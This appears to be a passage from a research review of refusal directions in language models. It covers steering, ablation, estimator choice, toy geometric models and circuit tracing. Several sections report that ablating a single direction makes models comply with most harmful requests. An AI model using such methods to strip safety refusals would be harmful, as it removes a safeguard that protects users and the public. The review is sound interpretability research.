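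The mixture also depended on the layer. At layer 13 of Qwen, the overall vector mainly produced content about cyberattacks, although the data covered many kinds of harm. At layer 20, its effects were more varied.

A refusal vector may be a similar mixture. Suppose two contrast sets produce vectors with the same refusal component of length 1 and unrelated topic components of length t. Their cosine is then 1/(1 + t²). If the topic components are as long as the refusal component, the cosine is 0.5, close to the average of 0.55 for the categories in Gemma. One stable refusal feature could therefore produce quite different vectors. The shared component may not be refusal, though. The dictionary entries are also limited, because they depend on the data and the dictionary's size and their descriptions rely on a language model's judgement.

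### Layers and token positions

In the forum study, the vectors from different layers of Qwen 1.8B Chat became similar from about layer 14 onwards, while in Llama 3.2 1B only vectors from neighbouring layers were similar. Ablating the best single vector made Qwen comply with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with 21 percent for Llama. The author concludes that some models represent refusal along one axis and others in a subspace.

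Vectors from two layers can have a low cosine even if the later one contains everything in the earlier one, because each layer adds to the residual stream. For example, if every layer adds a new perpendicular component of the same length to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the vectors at layers 8 and 16 have a cosine of 0.71, although the later one contains the whole of the earlier one. Similar vectors in late layers may mean only that the residual stream carries an earlier result forward. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from many middle and late layers were closely aligned, but ablation worked best with those from around layers 8 to 11.

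The weak effect in Llama 3.2 1B is better evidence, but it may partly reflect the choice of token. The forum study always used the final token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues selected the marker that closes the user's turn, five tokens from the end. Joad and colleagues chose the same token and layer for ablation in that model after their own search. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also measures activations five tokens from the end in Llama 3.1 8B, but at the final token in Qwen3 8B. A study that uses only the final token could therefore find a good vector in Qwen and miss the best one in Llama.

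Extracting at the final token probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same method reached about 80 percent compliance in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's size or training may also matter. Repeating the extraction at every template token in Llama 3.2 1B would show how much of the gap is due to position.

The author also ablated the four best vectors from Llama 3.2 1B together, which raised compliance from 21 to 36 percent. This fits the idea that refusal occupies a subspace, but it would also happen if each vector were a poor estimate of the same axis and the four together captured more of it. Wollschläger and colleagues found no such gain from combining layers in Gemma 2 2B.

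The model may represent the harmfulness of a prompt at one token and encode its refusal at another. Extracting the vector from a different token can therefore change what it measures, even if the prompts stay the same.

### Estimators

The formula can change the vector without any change in the activations. A difference in means uses only the two averages, whereas a linear classifier also takes account of how the activations vary within each group. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard classification method, uses

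w = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference in means and Σ describes the variation within the groups. Suppose that d is (2, 1) and that the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. LDA divides each coordinate of d by its variance and gives (0.5, 4). The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.55, although both methods used the same data and neither made an error.

The difference in means is the average difference between the groups, while LDA finds the direction that best separates them. If the first coordinate represents a widely varying subject and the second a consistent refusal signal, the LDA vector is closer to the refusal signal than the difference in means is. But when coordinates vary together, a classifier can weight a coordinate on which the groups do not differ, because that coordinate helps cancel noise in another.

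Braun compared a difference in means with two linear classifiers, LDA and logistic regression. He measured how well each vector separated the activations for his 36 behaviours, which did not include refusal. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups of activations overlapped along the difference in means but hardly at all along the classifier vectors. However, he measured this on the same 1,000 activations that he used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random, so the clean separation does not show that the classifiers found better directions.

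Most of the evidence on estimators for refusal compares the effects of different vectors. Without cosines between the vectors that different estimators produce from the same refusal prompts, and a noise ceiling for each estimator, it remains unclear how much the choice of formula matters in practice.

### Separating noise from a change of target

Researchers can correct a cosine for sampling error by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two noise ceilings. For two categories with an observed cosine of 0.5 and ceilings of 0.92 each, the corrected value is 0.54, so more prompts would bring the vectors only slightly closer together.

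New samples of the same prompts and changes in batching mostly add noise, at least in the models and layers where researchers have measured it. Changing the contrast set alters what the vector measures. Braun found the same pattern for other behaviours. When he varied the form of the prompts, the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of these comparisons also changed the token position, but vectors from prompts that all ended before the answer still had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44.

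These differences are evidence against the idea that any reasonable contrast set recovers the same refusal vector. They do not show whether the model has one refusal feature, because moderate cosine similarities could result from a single feature mixed with different topics, from several real features, or from vectors that are only a by-product of the prompts.

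## Whether different vectors do the same thing

Two vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this by adding and ablating vectors from their 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, these vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0.55. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly every request, but the effects of ablating them varied widely.

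### Adding the 11 vectors

The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Without steering, the model normally refuses half of each. The WildGuard classifier was used to classify each reply as a refusal or not. In a separate check, its labels matched the human label on 96 percent of the replies that the annotators agreed on.

In Gemma, adding any of the 11 vectors raised the refusal rate to at least 92 percent on both harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, ten of the vectors raised both rates to at least 85 percent. The eleventh, from incomplete requests, produced rates of 65 and 70 percent in Llama and left Qwen at about its usual 50 percent. Joad and colleagues conclude that the vectors act as a single control knob, with any of them making the model refuse more often.

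### What saturated steering can show

A refusal rate near 100 percent shows that a vector can push the model past its threshold for refusal, but not how far past, so a weak vector and a strong one can look the same. Gemma's results at lower strengths show differences that don't appear in the main comparison. The table averages the results for the seven safety categories (including XSTest) and for the four categories unrelated to harm.

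| Strength α | Harmless refused, safety vectors | Harmless refused, other vectors | Harmful refused, safety vectors | Harmful refused, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 22% | 95% | 93% |
| 30 | 65% | 39% | 98% | 94% |
| 60 | 99% | 63% | 100% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 99% |

At a strength of 30, the safety vectors made Gemma refuse 65 percent of harmless prompts, while the other vectors made it refuse only 39 percent. But at a strength of 60, the other vectors produced almost the same refusal rates on both harmless and harmful prompts as the safety vectors did at 30. This match at different strengths is better evidence for a single control knob than the saturated results are. It is informative mostly about harmless prompts, since refusal of harmful prompts was already close to its maximum at a strength of 10.

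The figures at the lowest strength are hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment. Gemma should refuse half of the harmless prompts without steering, but it refused less than a quarter on average after the researchers added a small amount of a refusal vector. The results may come from a different set of prompts, so comparing the vectors with each other is safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

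Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 for their main comparison in Gemma, which is not far outside the model's normal range. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured a gap of 146 between harmful and ordinary prompts along the difference-in-means vector at the same layer. Their prompts and token position differ from Joad and colleagues', so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

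Saturation does rule out the explanation that any vector would work. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. When both directions defining the plane were random, rotation had little or no effect in five of six models. Strong steering can also damage the replies, so a high refusal rate is informative only if they remain coherent. In experiments with persona traits, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the trait was most visible at low to moderate strengths, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased.

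### Changing how the model refuses

The 11 vectors differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model classified the replies. With either the vector from humanizing requests or the one from unsupported requests, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model steered with the humanizing vector replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the vector from incomplete requests, Gemma treated a clear request as unclear in 76 percent of its refusals.

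The pattern was weaker in the other models. With the humanizing vector, safety was still the most common reason for refusing, at 48 percent in Llama and 64 percent in Qwen. With the vector from incomplete requests, 60 percent of Qwen's replies were no longer refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova measured the change in wording more closely by keeping the decision to refuse nearly constant. They took ten prompts that ask Gemma 2 9B to reveal its hidden instructions, which the model already declines, and added a vector computed from harmful and ordinary prompts. They counted words and phrases such as "dangerous" and "illegal" in the responses. The count rose from 2.6 per 100 tokens without steering to 7.1 when the added vector was the size of the natural gap, and to 10.4 when it was twice that size. Random vectors of the same length gave counts between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than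 80 percent of the time, but it described a request for its instructions as harmful.

The list of phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects a more formulaic refusal. In the reverse experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added a vector extracted from questions about the model itself to harmful prompts, and phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. This increase is about a third as large as the first, although they call the effect an order of magnitude smaller, and the two phrase lists are not equivalent.

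### Ablating one vector at a time

If all 11 vectors were interchangeable, ablating any of them should suppress refusal about equally well. Joad and colleagues tested this on a common pool of more than 200 harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests that each model refused. Two of the vectors had no effect in Gemma, while the largest effect, in Qwen, was to suppress 73.5 percent of refusals. They report that a vector from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. They take this as evidence of a shared core.

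The detailed results in the paper's appendix do not support that description of the mixed vector:

| Prompts used to compute the vector | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| XSTest, main results | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| XSTest, appendix | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
| General safety (CoCoNot) | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
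| The other seven categories | 0.9–8.2% | 14.5–22.3% | 0–3.1% |
| Three prompts from each category, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Selected WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Filtered prompts from the categories, best of five draws | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The 87 percent figure for Qwen comes from a vector extracted from WildGuardMix alone. The figures for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five vectors extracted from prompts that had passed additional filters. Vectors made by simply taking three prompts from every category suppressed between 35 and 46 percent of refusals on average. In Gemma, that is far more than any single-category vector achieved. In Llama, it is about the same as the best single-category vector, and in Qwen, three single-category vectors did better.

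Mixing categories therefore does not explain why the strongest vectors were effective. The selected WildGuardMix prompts and the general safety category come from the same dataset, yet in Gemma, ablating the vector from the selected prompts suppressed 76 percent of refusals, while ablating the general safety vector suppressed 2 percent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because repeated samples within a category gave nearly identical vectors in Gemma. The researchers also filtered the two sets of prompts differently, one by the dataset's refusal labels and the other by the model's behaviour. Either the filtering changed the vector considerably, or small changes in a vector can have large effects when it is ablated.

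Results in Qwen also varied widely with the draw of prompts. The five mixed vectors suppressed between 17 and 64 percent of refusals. Each single-category figure comes from only one vector, so some of the differences between categories may disappear with another draw.

The results for the safety direction are also inconsistent. In a separate test, Joad and colleagues ablated what they call a safety-derived direction in Gemma. Refusal fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 15 percent in the seven safety categories, but remained between 34 and 45 percent in the other four. They present this as the effect of removing the safety axis, but the general safety vector suppressed only 1.8 percent of Gemma's refusals in the common pool. The two results almost certainly involve different vectors. The separate test may have used the selected WildGuardMix vector, which suppressed 96 percent of the refusals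 in Gemma's safety categories. However, that vector suppressed only 25 percent in the other categories, fewer than the separate test found.

Khindkar and Povarova separated two kinds of refusal more cleanly by switching off groups of 250 sparse autoencoder latents. Removing the group most associated with harmful prompts reduced refusal of those prompts from 100 to 55 percent, but the model still refused every question about its instructions. Removing the group associated with those questions reduced refusal of them to 35 percent but left refusal of harmful prompts at 95 percent. These percentages are imprecise because each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. A second judge also found that the model had replaced most of its lost refusals of questions about its instructions with softer deflections, so part of this result is another change of style.

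### A toy model with a shared part

A simple geometric model can explain why different vectors might look alike under addition but not under ablation. It is a toy model, with numbers chosen for illustration. Let s be a direction of length 1 that controls whether the model refuses, and give each category its own private direction pᵢ, also of length 1. All these directions are perpendicular to each other. The vector for category i is

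vᵢ = (s + pᵢ) / √2

Any two of these vectors have a cosine of 0.5 because they share only s. Adding αvᵢ to an activation raises its component along s by α/√2, or about 0.71α, regardless of the category. It also raises the component along the vector's private part by the same amount, which might affect the wording of the refusal.

Each vector has a cosine of 0.71 with s, so by the c² rule ablating it removes half of the shared component, as long as the activation has no component along the private direction. The average of all 11 vectors is much closer to s. In their sum, the shared part has 11 times the length it has in one vector, while the perpendicular private parts together have only √11 times the length. The share of the average's squared length that lies along s is therefore

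11² / (11² + 11) = 11/12

Ablating the average removes about 92 percent of the shared component. Suppose that harmful requests have a component of 10 along s, that harmless requests have 0, and that the model refuses whenever the component exceeds 4:

| Request and intervention | Component along s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no intervention | 0 | Answer |
| Harmless, add any one vector with α = 6 | 4.2 | Refusal |
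| Harmful, no intervention | 10 | Refusal |
| Harmful, ablate any one vector | 5 | Refusal |
| Harmful, ablate the average vector | 0.8 | Answer |

All 11 vectors can thus induce refusal even though none of them can suppress it alone. The model also fits the strengths needed in Gemma if s lies near the centre of the safety vectors. An axis through that centre would have an average cosine of 0.87 with the safety vectors and 0.48 with the other four, given the average cosines between the real vectors. Those four should then need about 1.8 times the strength for the same effect, which is close to the factor of two in the experiment.

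But the toy model fits the ablation results poorly. In it, a request from category i has components along both s and pᵢ. If the two components are equal, ablating vᵢ removes both, so every vector should at least suppress refusals in its own category. Each category supplies roughly an eleventh of the test prompts, so each vector should suppress about 9 percent of refusals. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 vectors suppressed less than 5 percent.

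This explanation also predicts that vectors extracted from all categories should work best. But using five prompts from each category instead of three made the average result slightly worse in all three language models, and prompts from one dataset worked better than either mixture. Some of this could be because the vectors' shared parts differ in size, or because later layers restore the component after ablation. Without such additions, the explanation covers why addition and ablation can give different results, but not why some vectors suppress refusal so much better than others.

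Adding any of the vectors would also cause refusal if each category had a separate mechanism that could trigger it alone. Behaviour alone cannot identify a unique vector or easily distinguish a shared part from separate mechanisms. One test would be to remove the supposed shared part from each vector and add only the remainder. If that still induced refusal, the shared part could not be the whole explanation.

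*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* makes a related distinction between refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. At the layer where the vectors for the two kinds were most similar, their cosines were 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. The study defines the common direction as the one halfway between the two vectors and reports that each unit vector has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it. This component always equals √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine, so it is not additional evidence of a shared feature. In the toy model, the true shared part would be shorter, with a length of √c, or 0.84 to 0.89, because the halfway direction also contains some of each vector's private part.

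The steering results in that study are more informative. Adding either vector generally increased refusal of both kinds of harmless control prompt, strongly in a Llama model and less so in a Gemma one. Because the study used separate controls, a shared pool of benign prompts cannot explain this similarity. In an illustrative pair of prompts, adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave, which is consistent with the toy model. However, classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, while those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals. This asymmetry would not be expected if the parts specific to each kind of refusal were equal.

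### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues, who found that one dimension is enough to control refusal of harmful requests, base that result on a success rate S(k) for k directions. For addition, a success is a coherent refusal of a harmless request. For ablation, it is a coherent reply that no longer refuses. A behaviour is t-dimensionally steerable if, for both interventions,

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

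These conditions describe when success stops improving, but not how high it must be. With one extraction method in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, control over refusal on instruction largely stopped improving after three dimensions, although ablation was still ineffective. The further requirement that control be reliable therefore has to exclude cases where success levels off at a low rate.

Addition also provides less information about dimensionality than the definition implies. With k directions, the intervention adds

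α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Wang, Miehling and colleagues choose the strengths on validation prompts and then keep them fixed, so the sum is the same vector for every prompt. If adding it works, one direction is enough to induce refusal, and a larger subspace only provides more candidates for that direction. Ablation, unlike addition, can test whether refusal has more than one dimension, because it can remove several components that matter for different prompts.

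In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, ablating one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when an instruction told the model to refuse them. The ablation had little effect when the instruction was to refuse every request.

An explicit instruction to refuse is therefore not enough by itself to overcome the ablation. This would be expected if the vector represents harm, because without the vector, an instruction to refuse harmful requests no longer seems to apply, but an instruction to refuse everything still does. A separate mechanism for general instructions would also explain this result.

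Even five directions did not reliably control refusal when the model was told to refuse, but the researchers extracted them from a different contrast and from activations at the end of completed replies. A fairer comparison would use the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse, and take the activations just before the reply in both cases.

Ablating three or five directions made Qwen's replies less coherent. The success rate fell because incoherent replies count as failures, so the drop does not mean that refusal returned. Wang, Miehling and colleagues suggest that the directions for refusal on instruction overlap with ones that support general abilities. Ablating random subspaces of the same size would show whether the damage is specific to those directions or comes from removing so much from the activation.

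Joad and colleagues' separate test in Gemma, which did not rely on completed replies, offers some support for a difference between kinds of refusal. Ablating one vector nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories but left more than a third of the refusals unrelated to harm. None of these prompts told the model to refuse, so an instruction cannot explain the result.

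## Whether the model itself writes and reads the direction

Steering, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as a causality test for probes, shows only that later layers respond to a vector that researchers supply. It doesn't show that the model writes that vector itself when it refuses a harmful request.

### Tests of writing and reading

The model computes with a direction r only if some components write it and later ones read it. If so, blocking that path should also change refusal in the predicted way. Writing is the easiest part to measure, because the component of an activation along r is a sum with one term per block:

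r·x = r·x₀ + (r·a₁ + r·m₁) + (r·a₂ + r·m₂) + …

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer i. A block writes along r in response to harm if its term is larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. For example, if r·x is 6 higher on harmful prompts and one attention block accounts for 4 of that, that block writes most of the difference.

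A component reads r if its output depends on r·x. To test this, researchers change r·x and measure the effect on the component's output. Ideally, the new value comes from another ordinary prompt, so that the activation stays realistic.

To test whether the model both writes and reads the direction r, researchers take the components that write along r, replace their outputs on a harmless prompt with their outputs on a harmful one, and measure the rise in refusal, T. They then repeat the replacement while holding r·x at its original value and measure the remaining rise, R. The difference, B = T − R, is the part of the effect that passes through r. If B is close to T, the components affect refusal through r, while if B is close to zero, they act by another route, however strongly they write along r.

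The circuit studies of 2026, which trace how components affect each other, mostly apply this logic to whole components, not to a single direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A refusal presumably starts with the model recognising that a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply.

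Researchers computed the average activation at each token for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that it answered and for harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, these harmful requests were closer to the harmful average, and these harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, so activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

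Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first of these tokens and a refusal direction from the second, both as differences in means. The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. They may differ partly because they come from different tokens, so the low cosine alone doesn't establish that they represent different properties. Adding either direction at its best layer also made Llama 3 refuse most or all harmless requests (94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction), although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

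To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two call for opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

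These opposite effects are good evidence that the two vectors do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no harm component. If it had both a harm component and a component that favors saying "No", these components would push the answer in opposite directions, and the task would show only which was stronger.

A contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can therefore capture recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both, depending on which token's activations are used. The vector that Arditi and colleagues selected for Llama-3 8B comes from the first template token, right after the token where Zhao and colleagues extract harmfulness, so it may contain more of the harmfulness direction than a vector from the end of the template would. The layer also matters, since *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge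 most in the late layers.

*Differentiated Directional Intervention* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) also divides the single refusal direction into one for detecting harm and one for carrying out the refusal. Its evidence comes from interventions that suppress refusal, not from tracing how an unedited model connects the two directions.

### Components that write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which blocks assemble the difference-in-means vector. They studied four models, from Gemma 2 2B to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2. They ablated the vector in the outputs of individual earlier blocks, rather than in the residual stream, and gradually narrowed the set to the blocks that mattered.

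In each model, 10 to 13 blocks remained, or 28 to 48 percent of the components before the layer where the vector was extracted. Ablating the vector in only these blocks reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the usual effect on refusal. Ablating it in all the others did almost nothing in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini but had a noticeable effect in Mistral and Qwen3 4B, where more of the writing to this direction seems to be redundant.

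This is stronger evidence than ordinary ablation that the model writes the direction, because it links the behaviour to what particular blocks add to the residual stream. It doesn't show which components later read the direction.

Siu and colleagues also report that the vector is sparse. They kept only the 51 to 54 percent of its coordinates that carry 95 percent of its squared length, and this preserved 86 to 99 percent of the full vector's effect. They suggest that refusal is partly aligned with the model's coordinate axes. But a vector of normally distributed random numbers also has 95 percent of its squared length in about 55 percent of its coordinates, so the refusal vector is hardly sparser than a random one. As a control, they rotated the vector at random but left the activations unchanged. This appears to turn it into a random direction, which would have little effect on refusal even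 with all its coordinates.

Attention blocks supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the vector. MLPs contributed more diffusely and sometimes reduced it.

An attention block has several heads, which move information between tokens separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* identifies heads that write along the direction common to both kinds of refusal. In all three models tested, ablating the top five heads reduced the component along that direction more than ablating random heads did. Copying the top heads' outputs into harmless control prompts increased the component. But the researchers chose these heads for how well their outputs aligned with the direction, so the selection nearly guarantees both results. The paper cautions that the results do not establish a complete causal circuit.

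### Components that read it

Adding a vector from outside helps identify the components that read it, because any later component that changes must be responding to the vector, directly or indirectly. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added refusal vectors to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B and traced which connections between later components carried the effect. Roughly 10 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce 85 percent of the effect.

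An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, and values, which are the information it takes from those tokens. When Cheng and colleagues held all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 9 percent of its effect on average. It lost 64 percent when they held the values fixed, and 45 percent when they removed the added vector from the inputs to the MLPs. The vector therefore acts mainly through the MLPs and the information that heads pass on, and hardly affects which tokens the heads draw on.

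Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means vector in Gemma and Llama with two vectors trained on example replies. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted through largely the same connections, and the connections found for one vector also carried the effects of the others. Different vectors might therefore have similar effects on refusal because later components respond only to a part that the vectors share. Consistent with this, most of the effect remained when the researchers kept only the 4 to 15 percent of coordinates with the most influence on the output and set the rest to zero.

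Shared connections do not prove a shared direction, however, because one connection can carry many directions at once. The experiment also does not show whether the same components read the direction when the model refuses without steering.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses content from prompts, instead of an added steering vector, to test whether the model reads the direction. In a Llama model, removing harmful content from the activations at layers 8, 12 or 14 reduced refusal by 0.11 to 0.20 on the study's scale. At layer 16, the reduction was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero, although adding harmful content there still increased refusal by 0.142. The paper's explanation is that the decision to refuse forms before layer 16. If so, later layers would no longer need the information about harm, even though they can still respond to it. In an OLMo model, the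 decision seems to form later, because removing harmful content at layer 16 still reduced refusal substantially.

### From attention to MLPs in base and chat models

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, followed a longer part of the path in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They first measured how well a linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using only the output of one block. They then measured how much that output increased the model's preference for refusal words. For this second measurement, they converted activations into token scores as if each layer were the last and calculated

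E(x) = log Σ exp(scores of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance tokens)

A block's refusal writing is the change in E when the model adds the block's output. Weng and colleagues compared this change between harmful and harmless prompts.

Averaged over layers, harmfulness was easier to detect in attention outputs than in MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs wrote more strongly to the refusal direction than the attention blocks. In six models that can reason in writing before answering, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the models wrote strongly to the refusal direction only at the start of the answer.

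The base models already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and further training did not consistently improve this. However, it increased how much the MLPs wrote along the refusal direction in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, and the median share of positive MLP writing from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 percent. This fits Kissane and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning strengthens refusal in models that already refuse some requests. The main comparison used a chat template only for the chat models, but the increase also appeared in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues tested with identical inputs and token positions.

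Weng and colleagues found a prominent role for MLPs, whereas Siu and colleagues found that attention dominates. Both results could be right, because Siu and colleagues measured the difference-in-means vector in the layers before its extraction point, and Weng and colleagues measured support for refusal words, which mostly arises near the output. Attention could supply the information about harm in earlier layers, and later MLPs could convert it into a refusal.

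Weng and colleagues tested this connection with 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced the outputs of several attention layers just before the reply with those from the paired prompt, and measured the change in E at the end of the network. They then repeated the replacement while holding the outputs of selected later MLPs at their original values. The table shows how much of the change this blocked in models that answer without reasoning first, and how much was blocked by holding a random set of later MLPs fixed instead.

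| Model | Attention outputs copied from | Blocked by selected MLPs | Blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful prompt | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful prompt | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmful prompt | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless prompt | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Harmful prompt | 19% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Harmless prompt | 11% | not tested |

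In a separate comparison on the first three models, keeping later attention outputs constant blocked at most 19 percent of the change, and in two of the models it made the change larger. The replies also changed. Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless prompts without intervention, 58 after the replacement, and 16 when the selected MLP outputs stayed at their original values.

Of the circuit studies, this one comes closest to tracing a complete path, because Weng and colleagues used values from real prompts, blocked an intermediate step and checked the replies. The path is not very specific in Gemma, where holding random MLPs fixed blocked nearly as much of the effect as holding the selected ones fixed, and it accounts for little of the effect in Qwen3.5. The study also doesn't show that the path passes through a refusal direction, because holding an MLP's output fixed blocks everything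 the MLP writes, and E measures a preference for certain words. The late MLPs might affect only the wording of a refusal that was already determined.

### Paths between attention heads

Other studies look for paths between individual heads. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a harmful word. In six models, they identified "detection heads", which draw more on the harmful word than on its harmless replacement, and "refusal heads", which write along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply. Switching off the detection heads weakened what the refusal heads wrote along that direction, and switching off MLP units that write along the same direction weakened it more.

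These results show that later components that write the direction depend on earlier components. But switching off a head removes everything it writes, including information unrelated to harm, so the later components may depend on something other than a harmfulness direction.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, swapped the outputs of attention heads between 120 pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts, using political censorship and refusal of harmful requests as test cases. In Qwen3 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 2 2B, he found a "gate" head in a middle layer that influences later heads. In Qwen, the gate draws mainly on the politically sensitive word. With the gate switched off, 10 of the 14 later heads tested across the three models contributed less to refusal.

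The gate has small effects. Replacing its output on a sensitive prompt with its output on the neutral one closed 1 to 8 percent of the gap in the model's preference for the neutral prompt's reply. In a test of generated replies, Phi refused all 30 prompts with or without the gate, and still refused 18 after an intervention on 26 heads. Frank describes the gate as a trigger that depends on later computation to produce refusal.

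*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result for single heads. When one head's output was replaced with its output on a prompt that the model had answered, the change reversed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones.

If removing any single head has only a weak effect on refusal, that is evidence against the idea that one small component controls it. The result is still consistent with a single refusal direction, because many heads and MLPs can write along the same direction, and removing one of them changes their combined output only slightly.

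### A harm axis perpendicular to refusal

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report that the directions for recognising harm and for refusal are nearly perpendicular in Sarvam-30B, although one might expect them to be similar if recognising harm leads to refusal. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few.

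Kompella and Mahajan extracted a harm axis from harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction from activations at the point where the model either refused or complied. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 in every layer. The difference between the refusing and complying activations grew from a length of 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, the last layer.

The harm axis nevertheless influences refusal. When the researchers added it at layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of the harmless ones. Adding random vectors of the same length made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful prompts. Adding the harm axis in a single pass through the network made a refusal word more likely when measured at layer 10, but the effect disappeared before the output.

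Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision whether to refuse forms as the model generates text. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the harm signal may change that reasoning, which then leads to a refusal. They warn that this account may not apply to models that answer directly.

The refusal direction, by contrast, changed the outcome in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but the result suggests that a vector can clearly separate refusals from other replies because it reflects a decision the model has already made, in which case it would predict refusal without causing it.

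They also estimated what each block contributes to the refusal word. In the last layer, the experts pushed strongly towards refusal and the attention block pushed against it almost as strongly. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, which supports the estimate for that block. Amplifying the experts' output damaged the text, so that intervention provides little evidence about their normal role.

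*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar separation for questions about made-up people and things. In four models, the direction that detected a fake entity was nearly perpendicular to the one associated with refusal. Yet Llama refused such questions, while Gemma usually invented an answer. A low cosine between the two directions therefore doesn't show whether one leads to the other.

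### Whether stages count as one feature or several

The single-feature view allows for a model that first recognises harm, then decides to refuse, and then words the refusal, as long as every route to refusal passes through one direction at the decision stage. The harmfulness direction would then be a cause of the refusal feature, like the smaller directions that Pan and colleagues found, rather than a second refusal feature.

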